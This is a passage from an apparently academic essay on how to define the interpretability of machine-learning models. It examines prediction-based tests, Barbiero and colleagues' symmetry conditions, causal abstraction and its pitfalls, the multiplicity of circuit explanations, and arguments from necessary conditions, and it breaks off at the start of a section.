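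This is a good reply to the clerk, but people can also predict a model's output without knowing anything about the model. You can predict what a calculator will display for 12 × 12 because you know the answer. Similarly, a doctor could predict the output of an accurate diagnostic model by making the diagnosis herself. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's mistakes in the test, which helps because a doctor who relies only on medical knowledge will predict those cases wrongly.

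A different defence is to compare the user's reasoning with the model's, as Pan and Zhang's stricter definition and Barbiero and colleagues' idea of inference equivariance both do. The clerk fails Pan and Zhang's test because nothing in her memory corresponds to the model's intermediate steps. However, she could memorise those too, as extra columns in the table. The requirement also excludes people who reach the same output by another sensible route, such as someone who works out a 15% tip by adding 10% and 5% when the till multiplies by 0.15. Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can list all the ways people recognise a handwritten 4. In practice, they show users what each part of a network responds to and ask whether it means anything to them, so they still rely on the judgment that the definition was supposed to replace.

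### Understanding without prediction: the chess engine

Suppose a programmer writes a chess engine that tries sequences of moves to a fixed depth, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and picks the move that leads to the best score against the strongest replies. She can explain every line of the code, but she can't predict the engine's move in a difficult position because she can't examine millions of positions in her head. A grandmaster who has never seen the code would probably predict more of its moves. A definition based on predicting moves therefore implies that the grandmaster understands the engine better than the programmer does.

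A similar problem arises with language models. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. An observer can fully understand this reasoning and still not know whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues limit the problem by testing only cases that differ from the original in at most two features. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suggest that such tests may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

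A defender of the definition could say that the programmer understands the engine's algorithm but not the function it computes, and that Räz wanted to understand the function. A low score would be correct for an opponent preparing to play against the engine. This defense seems right, but it means the definition covers only one kind of interpretability, and a programmer who has to fix the engine needs the other kind, an understanding of its algorithm.

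Defenders could instead widen the test to cover where a system fails and how it would behave if altered. The programmer can predict that the engine will miss a trap beyond its search depth, or that it will give up more to keep its bishops if she doubles their value in the formula. The grandmaster would find these questions harder. The wider test also rules out the clerk, whose table is useless as soon as someone alters the bank's model. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and that choice can reverse the result, since the grandmaster does better than the programmer on questions about moves but worse on questions about changes to the code.

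## Defining interpretability by symmetries between model and user

The score on a prediction test depends on who chooses the questions. Barbiero and colleagues instead compare the model with the user directly. In their view, a model is interpretable to someone if it matches, in specified ways, a model that person could hold in their head. They call these matches symmetries, a mathematical term for what stays the same under a transformation, as a circle does when you rotate it.

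The idea began in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025). Later that year, in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues made it a definition with one condition. In their 2026 paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues require four conditions, which they state in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. We can explain the conditions without it.

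### Inference equivariance

Suppose a model looks at pictures of the digits 0 and 1, some of them red, and decides whether the digit is even. Internally it uses two numbers, X₁ and X₂, and its output is Y. A user translates X₁ = 1 as "a one", X₂ = 1 as "red" and Y = 1 as "even". If a picture has X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 0, she can reach an answer in her own terms by two routes:

- Predict, then translate: the model outputs Y = 1, which means "even".
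- Translate, then predict: the numbers mean "not a one, not red", and she works out for herself that the digit is even.

Inference equivariance requires the two routes to agree for every input x:

translation of model(x) = user's prediction from the translation of x

Barbiero and colleagues call a model partially interpretable if the model and the user agree for only some inputs. They also point out that explaining a model through a simpler copy doubles the work, because someone has to check both that the copy matches the model and that the user matches the copy.

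This condition formalises the idea of predicting a model's output, but it is very weak if we can choose any translation and any user. Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is then interpretable in principle. The translation could even include the model's output. If it turned an X-ray into "an X-ray that this model calls cancerous", anyone could predict the output. In 2026, Barbiero and colleagues concluded that predicting the output is necessary but not enough, and they added a condition for each of three problems.

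### Information invariance

The first problem is that nobody can check every input. A 10 by 10 image with black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible versions. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

Information invariance requires a summary of the input, Z, that keeps everything relevant to the output. Once you know Z, the full input X tells you nothing more about the output Y:

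I(Y; X | Z) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The summary must also be much smaller than the input:

H(Z) ≪ H(X)

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, and a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of entropy. If a model's output depends only on which of three features an image contains (a loop, a line or a dot), a user can check 2³ = 8 combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰ images.

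According to Barbiero and colleagues, sparse decision trees can meet this condition because they ignore most inputs. Feature attribution methods don't meet it because they score each input, such as a pixel, by its influence on the output, with no guarantee that the scores lead to a smaller summary.

This problem arises only if we want certainty about every input. If a user correctly predicts the model's output on all of 3,000 randomly drawn images, she can be 95% confident that she would be wrong on fewer than about one in 1,000 images from the same source.

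Knowing the form of the model can also make checking easier. Barbiero and colleagues state a theorem that checking takes fewer steps than going through the full table if and only if there is a lossless summary with fewer variables and a sound translation. The "only if" part fails when we know more about the functions. For example, we can check whether two formulas that are both linear in 100 pixels agree everywhere with 101 checks and no summary, because it is enough that they agree on the blank image and on the 100 images with a single black pixel.

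The entropy condition is the vaguest part of the definition, because "much smaller" has no threshold. It also excludes some very simple models. Consider this formula, in which each input is 1 or 0:

price = 200,000 + 50,000 × lift + 20,000 × balcony

The four possible apartments have four different prices, so the price reveals both inputs. Any summary that preserves the price must therefore contain at least as much information as the inputs, and H(Z) can't be smaller than H(X), let alone much smaller. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretable models as those that satisfy all four symmetries. Taken literally, their definition implies that nobody can interpret this formula.

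They probably don't intend this, since they introduce the summary as a remedy for models that would take too many steps to check. Requiring the summary only for those models would make sense. Even then, entropy depends on which inputs are common, so the same model could pass with one hospital's patients and fail with another's.

### Concept-closure invariance

A translation can produce the right predictions and still get the meanings wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two doors is open. A user who mixes up the model's variables for the front and back doors will predict the alarm perfectly, but she will send the guard to the wrong door.

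Concept-closure invariance rules this out. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of words paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that all the words describe, and the words are exactly those that describe all the objects. A translation is sound if it keeps the objects the same. "Black" can become the French "noir", because both words describe the same things, but not "un", which means "one". Similarly, the things a model treats as red must be the things the user calls red.

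This condition excludes decision trees and additive models that work on raw pixels, however simple they are. It also addresses a problem that Räz set aside, that of "component 17", the engineered input that a doctor couldn't connect to her patients. Concept bottleneck models are designed to meet the condition. They first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as "red" or "round", and then compute their output from those concepts alone.

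Finding the right translation can be hard in practice. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that several translations may fit the data and the model equally well, so someone has to supply more information. In the alarm example, a guard could do this by opening one door and seeing which variable changes.

### Structural invariance and the XOR example

Even if a user knows what every concept means, the rule that connects the concepts to the output may be too complicated for her. Structural invariance requires this rule to belong to the user's hypothesis space, the set of models she can reason about.

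Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their model is probabilistic, and with numbers chosen for illustration it becomes:

P(Y = 1) = σ(6 × (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) − 3)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The expression in brackets is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the model gives either σ(3), about 95%, or σ(−3), about 5%.

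A student can reason only about models of the form σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). She needs b = −3 to match the model when both inputs are 0, and w₁ = w₂ = 6 to match it when only one input is 1. But when both inputs are 1, her formula gives σ(6 + 6 − 3) = σ(9), which is almost 100%.

A researcher can also reason about a bend in the formula:

σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ × max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1} + b)

The extra term is zero unless both inputs are 1. If a₁ = a₂ = 6, a₃ = −12 and b = −3, the researcher's formula matches the model every time.

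| x₁ | x₂ | Model | Student | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 99.99% | 5% |

The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. No other choice of weights would help the student, because the first three rows determine all three of her numbers.

This condition excludes models that connect concepts to outputs through an unrestricted neural network. Barbiero and colleagues also exclude sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They argue that a medical risk score should never fall when a risk factor rises, and that a network that doesn't guarantee this is therefore not interpretable for risk scoring, however accurate.

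Räz found no mathematical property that explains why both linear formulas and small trees are easy to understand. Structural invariance suggests that the two don't have to share such a property, as long as the same person can reason about both. Barbiero and colleagues therefore treat linearity and sparsity as properties that suit particular users.

However, whether the student can interpret the model depends on her concepts as well as her reasoning. If "exactly one of the two" is already a concept for her, the model can be written as σ(6 × exactly-one − 3), which has the form she can handle. Whether she counts as able to interpret XOR therefore depends on which concepts someone chooses to list as hers.

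### Testing the definition

A useful definition should say for whom a model is interpretable, and the symmetry definition does so more precisely than most. It can also account for purpose if we treat a nurse at a bedside and the same nurse with a free afternoon as two users with different hypothesis spaces.

The definition can be tested on small models, as the XOR example shows. For larger ones, testing it would require knowing what the user means by each concept for every object the model might encounter. In practice, people label a sample and hope that the match extends to the rest.

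The definition handles many of the clear cases correctly. It excludes a large network presented as a list of numbers, because the numbers don't correspond to the user's concepts. Without the entropy condition, it would accept the price formula. But suppose a neural network labels scans "tumour" or "no tumour" and always agrees with a certain radiologist. We can treat "tumour" as the model's only concept and let the output equal that concept. The summary is tiny, the concept applies to the same scans for the network and the radiologist, and the rule is extremely simple. All four conditions hold, even though the radiologist may have no idea how the network gets from pixels to "tumour".

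She is like the doctor who predicts a diagnostic model's output by making the diagnosis herself. The conditions restrict what a model does after it has recognised its concepts, but do little to restrict how it recognises them, and recognising them takes up most of the computation in an image model.

### Has the difficulty moved to the user?

Barbiero and colleagues describe the user's hypothesis space by properties such as linearity, which are "assumed to be given". This assumption raises the most serious objection to their definition. To find out which models a nurse can reason about, we would have to show her some models and test her, which performance-based definitions already do. "The models she can reason about" also means nearly the same as "the models that are interpretable to her".

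The definition is still useful because it separates a psychological question about the nurse from a mathematical question about the model, and only the first requires experiments with people. If a few tests showed that a nurse can handle any sum of up to five inputs, we could check thousands of models without consulting her again.

The saving depends on whether people's abilities fall into neat mathematical families, and experiments give some reason to doubt this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the output of a linear formula better when it had two features than when it had eight, so "linear" is too broad a family. Many of Slack and colleagues' participants made mistakes even with a small decision tree, so the ability to reason about a model is a matter of degree. A realistic hypothesis space would need limits on size and an allowance for error, and the definition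 includes no method for setting either.

The definition also requires only that a matching model exist in the user's hypothesis space, not that she has found it. A simple formula she has never seen would count as interpretable to her. That seems right for a definition of what she could understand, but certifying a model as interpretable wouldn't show that anyone has understood it.

### Objections that Barbiero and colleagues consider

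Barbiero and colleagues discuss two objections besides the claim that no definition is possible. One is that symmetries may not capture everything people mean by interpretability. For example, researchers don't agree on what "simple" means, and they may discover further properties that matter. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the four symmetries cover properties already discussed in the literature, and that researchers can add or refine symmetries as new properties emerge.

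This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it makes it hard to refute the hypothesis that four symmetries suffice, because an uninterpretable model that satisfies all four would be treated as a reason to add a fifth.

The other objection is that the mathematics will put off many interpretability researchers. Barbiero and colleagues admit a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, and say that readers can follow each symmetry through examples. They are right, and the main obstacle to using the definition is finding out what an actual student can reason about, which anyone who follows the XOR example still has to do.

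### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns the definition into a procedure for designing models. The designer starts with premises about what a particular user can understand, expresses each premise as a symmetry, and derives a constraint from each symmetry. The constraint is expressed as a number that is zero when the model complies. The designer can penalise violations during training or build the model so that it can't violate the constraint. Different premises lead to different theories of interpretability.

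For users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three symmetries:

- Concepts must keep their order. If the user thinks one apple is rounder than another, the model's score for "round" must be higher for that apple. The exact scores don't matter.
- The output can change only if a shared concept changes. Turning an apple upside down makes it no less round, so it can't affect the prediction.
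- The rule from concepts to output must stay the same under transformations that suit the user.

The last of these lets us test whether a rule belongs to a family without writing out its formula. At any point, a linear function equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side. For f(c) = 2c, the average of f(2) and f(4) is 6, which is f(3). For f(c) = c², the average is 10, but f(3) is 9, so a user who can reason only linearly can't interpret this rule.

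The definition no longer includes the entropy condition, so the problem of the price formula no longer arises. The hypothesis space is still an input, because someone has to say which transformations suit the user. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of premises depends on the user and calls for user studies, whereas a model can be checked against fixed premises through mathematics and measurement.

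In one experiment, the researchers made copies of a picture of a digit, each redder than the last, and tested whether three models that handle both images and text (CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2) could rank them by redness. The models often disagreed with one another and with the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answers when the same two pictures swapped places. The researchers then used Moondream2's internal representation to match each picture to the most similar of a set of ordered examples, and recovered the order perfectly. So the information was in Moondream2's internal representation, but the model didn't use it properly in its answers. These errors matter because developers use such models to label concepts for other models.

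Another experiment tested the step-by-step reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote alongside its answers. Small internal changes that would alter the prediction were supposed to alter the written reasoning too, and the researchers measured how far the model violated this requirement. Violations were consistently above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is not enough to make a model interpretable. The result suggests that the prediction depends on much that the reasoning leaves out, but it doesn't show that the reasoning has no influence.

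Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, did much better. The violation fell below 0.1 when the researchers kept only the 500 or so most active concepts, though they acknowledge that 500 are still too many for a person to inspect. When they restricted the model to 16, its predictions depended on exactly those 16 but became less accurate.

Concepts rarely capture everything useful for a prediction, so Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models with a second component, called a residual, that supplies what the concepts miss. In their own design, the residual can't affect how the concept-based part learns. Turning on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of the related words, so a user could steer the model. But with the residual off, the model predicted text only about as well as one restricted to concepts.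 Barbiero and colleagues list this design as obeying the rule that only a change in a shared concept may change the output, but the guarantee covers only the concept-based part, because the residual can draw on information that the concepts miss as well as on the concepts themselves.

None of these experiments measured whether people understood the models. Barbiero and colleagues say that user studies could in principle refute the claim that a person can predict or control a model's behaviour. One such study could test which rules each participant can reason about, then show each of them two equally accurate models, only one of which satisfies the symmetries for that participant. If participants predicted both models' behaviour equally well, the symmetries would measure something other than interpretability.

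## Defining a correct description of a network's mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to describe how a network computes a concept such as "tumour" from pixels, which the symmetry conditions leave open. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the mathematical theory of how networks learn to physics. To know when they have succeeded, mechanistic interpretability researchers need a definition of a correct description. Defining a correct description is a narrower goal than defining interpretability, because a correct description can still be too long for anyone to follow.

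### Four conditions on an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions.

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the neural network itself and not the software around it. A chatbot also includes a rule for picking each word from the network's probabilities, and perhaps a search tool. This condition excludes explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand, which is a product of the whole system.
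- **Ontic.** The explanation refers only to things that exist. It can't be that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, since there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** The explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
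- **Falsifiable.** Some possible observation would count against the explanation. "The network combines whatever features it needs" fails, because no experiment could contradict it.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. For correctness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a stricter idea called explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activity at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. The person who adds 10% and 5% to get the same 15% tip as the till is behaviourally faithful to it, but their intermediate values don't match the till's.

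Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation still depends on the reader's concepts and purpose. They also admit that their field depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, an unproven conjecture that people can understand what matters in these networks.

We still need to define "closely match" in a way that lets us compare, for example, an explanation with three variables to a network with thousands of neurons.

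### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed answer. It has three parts: a simple algorithm that might explain the network, a map that translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a set of interventions, which are deliberate changes to those states or variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention:

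translation of (the network's state after the change) = the algorithm's state after the matching change

Barbiero and colleagues' inference equivariance also compares two routes to an answer, but only when the model runs normally. Here the two routes must still agree after someone changes an intermediate value in the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. Their hypothesis is that it computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test this, they propose an interchange intervention:

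1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and copy the part of its state that supposedly stores S.
3. Run it on the base input again, but paste in the copied part.

Making the same swap in the algorithm gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12. Suppose the network has two internal neurons, A = x + y and B = z, and outputs A + B. Pasting in A = 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted.

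A single match can occur even when the description is wrong. Suppose neuron A stores x and neuron B stores y + z, but a researcher believes that B stores x + y. Pasting in B = 11 gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. The mistake shows up if the source is (4, 5, 7), because the algorithm still gives 12 but the network now gives 13. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report the share of pairs that match, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

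### When no single neuron stores the sum

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Consider an adder with these neurons:

A = 2(x + y) − z

B = (x + y) + 2z

output = 0.2A + 0.6B

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 21 | 15 |
| Base with A from the source | 12 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Base with B from the source | 3 | 21 | 13.2 |
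| Base with x + y from the source | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Copying either neuron alone fails, and copying both reproduces the source. But we can calculate the sum from the two neurons together, since x + y = (2A + B)/5 and z = (2B − A)/5. If we translate the state into these two quantities, change the sum to 9, keep z at 3 and translate back, we get A = 15 and B = 15, and the output is 12. This translation is called an alignment map.

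*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network that needed such a map. The network computed whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for example whether the objects matched in both pairs. Researchers couldn't find the expected algorithm in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

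The method can also show that a network lacks a given structure. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained two language models on a hard test of logical inference. One, based on BERT, got 88% right and partly matched the algorithm that had generated the correct answers. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares five hypotheses about how much of a three-number sum each layer of GPT-2 small has computed: nothing, the sum of one of the three possible pairs, or the full sum.

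Causal abstraction makes faithfulness precise, but it doesn't measure how easy an explanation is to understand. Every network is a perfect causal abstraction of itself, with each neuron mapped to itself, but this mapping doesn't help anyone understand the network. A definition of interpretability would also have to require an explanation that a person can follow.

### With an unrestricted map, almost anything matches

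The basic definition doesn't require the alignment map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
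- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a map of unlimited complexity can act as an enormous lookup table. If each input produces a distinct state, the map can match each state to its input. If every output is reachable, the map can always supply a state that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

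The assumptions exclude some networks. The adder with A = x + y and B = z ends in the same state for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). No map could make it match an algorithm that starts by computing x + z, because that sum differs between the two inputs. However, Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are first set at random, if we ignore rounding.

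A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the researchers tried to train such maps. They used the Pythia family of language models and a simple task in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer.

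With flexible non-linear maps, this algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size, even though those models couldn't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most complex map gave an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once that model was fully trained.

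This makes the unrestricted definition far too permissive. An untrained network has no method for picking the right name, but under this definition it does. The theorem also undermines the definition for trained networks. If every correct algorithm for a task matches, a match shows only that the network solves the task, which we already knew, and not how it does so.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Under Geiger and colleagues' 2025 definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. Most researchers choose linear maps, partly because later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, and a linear-only definition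 would miss their mechanism.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can amplify a signal. Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Räz had the same difficulty with MARS, where someone has to decide how many variables a split should count for.

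A more promising restriction is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, which is what we would expect if the map, rather than the network, was supplying the method. Testing on new sentences with familiar names hadn't revealed this, so the choice of test inputs matters.

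Linear maps have since proved less safe than they looked. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere, the model stores a number n that determines whether the next verb is singular (n < 0) or plural (n > 0).

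Suppose, with invented values, that the gender neuron g is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that n is −1 for both. A linear map can treat g + n as one variable and g − n as another. In the sentence about the man, we replace g + n, which is −4, with its value for the woman, which is 2, and leave g − n at −2. Translating back gives g = 0 and n = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but that link comes only from the map.

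Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models too. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They trained a linear map that seemed to find a variable tracking whether to carry a one, and interventions on it changed the answers as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. They acknowledge that models can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps.

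### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even if better restrictions eliminate all the spurious matches, several good explanations could remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

They tried both of the common ways to look for a mechanism. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

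The other way is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

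These are toy networks, and the evidence so far is mixed on whether larger ones, with more to do, leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that recognised handwritten digits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several circuits that overlap very little and all reproduce the same behaviour. There are so many possible circuits that some very different ones produce nearly the same result, and if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, small differences don't change it.

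On that reasoning, alternatives should be easier to find when a model is confident. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models from three families, alternatives were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. This second study searched only within a chosen group of neurons, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do show that how many explanations researchers find depends partly on where they look.

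### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues make a case for each answer. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so is good enough. For example, physicists aren't thought to be prevented from understanding a pendulum by having both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

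The case for uniqueness is that these explanations conflict. If a neuron computes "A or B" according to one explanation and something else according to another, at least one seems to be wrong about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need uniqueness for their theory, because they define a faithful explanation as one that matches the network's single ideal explanation. To show that there is only one, they adapt an argument for believing scientific theories, which is that if a theory keeps making successful new predictions, it would be a miracle if it weren't roughly true. This is a reason to trust a successful explanation, but it doesn't show that only one can succeed, since thousands did for the XOR network.

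Uniqueness matters more when someone else has to rely on the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers companies that submit a circuit to a regulator as evidence of how their model works. It varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and finds that different choices can produce different circuits, which aren't functionally interchangeable. A regulator who receives one circuit therefore can't assume that another competent team would have found the same mechanism.

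A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests how to decide when having several explanations is a problem. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose between these two, because they are the same size. But if we force A to 0 while the input is 1, the explanation that mentions only A predicts an output of 0, and the network still outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B fails in the same way when we force B to 0. Only the explanation that includes both neurons passes every test.

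So uniqueness doesn't seem necessary for understanding, but some disagreements between explanations have to be resolved. If two explanations make the same predictions about every change we might make to the network, we can use either, as physicists do. If their predictions differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and an experiment can show which. Many of the XOR explanations may be incomplete, since each covers only some of the neurons. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction has to account for all of a network's states, which current practice doesn't do.

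Researchers haven't settled on a standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. It proposes judging claims about mechanisms on five separate dimensions, and lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the open problems. In the two-neuron network, the standard matters in practice because an engineer who knew only about A might disable it to stop the output, and the output would continue.

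## How an argument from a necessary condition works

To show that a model is not interpretable, we don't have to define interpretability first. It is enough to find something that interpretability requires and show that the model lacks it. If I stands for "the model is interpretable" and N for the thing it requires, the argument runs:

1. If I, then N.
2. Not N.
3. Therefore, not I.

Logicians call this form modus tollens. Line 1, the linking premise, ties the informal concept to a condition that can be stated precisely. A proof or an experiment supports line 2. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue this way, with the shortness of an explanation as N, because researchers have found interpretability hard to formulate.

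### What a linking premise can and can't do

A linking premise is a single claim about interpretable models, whereas a definition has to classify every model correctly. People who disagree about the definition can therefore accept the same premise. For example, someone who defines interpretability by test scores and someone who defines it by symmetries could agree that a person who understands a model will sometimes predict it better than a person who has never seen it.

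Mathematicians also prove things about concepts they haven't defined. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives an example from the theory of computation. Students first learn that a function is computable if someone could work out its values step by step, following fixed rules. Before they see any formal definition, they can prove that some computable functions are not primitive recursive, which means roughly that no program can compute them if the length of every loop has to be fixed before the loop starts. The proof goes as follows. List all the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define a new function:

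g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

The function g differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and from each fₙ at n, so it isn't on the list. But we can compute g(n) by finding the nth function, working out its value at n and adding one. The only informal premise is that following these steps counts as computing. Smith calls this "a mathematical proof by any sane standard".

The logician Georg Kreisel defended such reasoning in the 1960s under the name "informal rigour". Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct his method as a way to connect common concepts to mathematically precise ones through "bridging principles", which include what we have called linking premises. They distinguish using the method to settle an open question that involves a common concept from using it to define the concept in precise terms. An argument from a necessary condition settles a question without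 defining the concept.

The argument also can't show that a model is interpretable. A model that has N may or may not be interpretable, just as an even number may or may not be divisible by six. A regulator with a list of ten necessary conditions could reject many models, but couldn't certify any as interpretable.

### How the argument can fail

Modus tollens is a valid form, so if the conclusion is false, either a premise is false or a word changes meaning partway through the argument.

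A linking premise may be true of one kind of interpretability and false of another. For example, a linear model with a million inputs fails Lipton's test of simulatability but has what he calls algorithmic transparency, which concerns only its training. If someone concludes from the model's size that it "is not interpretable", the conclusion holds only for simulatability.

N must also mean the same thing in both premises. In the example of the chess engine and its programmer, anyone who understands the engine can plausibly predict it, if "predict" means knowing what kinds of mistake it will make. But nobody can predict it if "predict" means working out its move in every position without a computer. Together, these two claims seem to prove that the programmer doesn't understand her own engine. The mistake is easy to see here, but harder to see when a mathematician gives a formal condition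 the same name as the informal idea behind it.

Finally, the proof has to cover the model in question. Many impossibility theorems concern the worst case. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can tell that a program that only prints "hello" once will stop. The result of Bassan and colleagues about additive models built from neural networks has the same limitation. An explanation that is hard to compute for these models in general might be easy to compute for the one a particular hospital uses. Suzuki and Wang avoid relying on the worst case by averaging a task's complexity over the inputs and outputs that actually occur.

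### How much to require

Suppose a critic wants to show that a loan officer can't interpret her bank's model, and considers three conditions:

- She can predict every one of the model's decisions.
- She can predict at least 95% of them.
- She can predict them better than someone who has never seen the model.

A single mistake refutes the claim that she can predict every decision, but few people would accept perfect prediction as a requirement for understanding. The requirement that she do better than a stranger to the model is much harder to deny because it is weaker, but for the same reason the critic will struggle to show that she fails it. Whenever one condition implies another, the weaker one is at least as safe to assume and at least as hard to refute. The critic therefore needs a condition weak enough for opponents to accept but strong enough to be false. The Alignment Research Center,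 a non-profit, works with a chain of conditions, each implied by the one before.

### When the premises are uncertain

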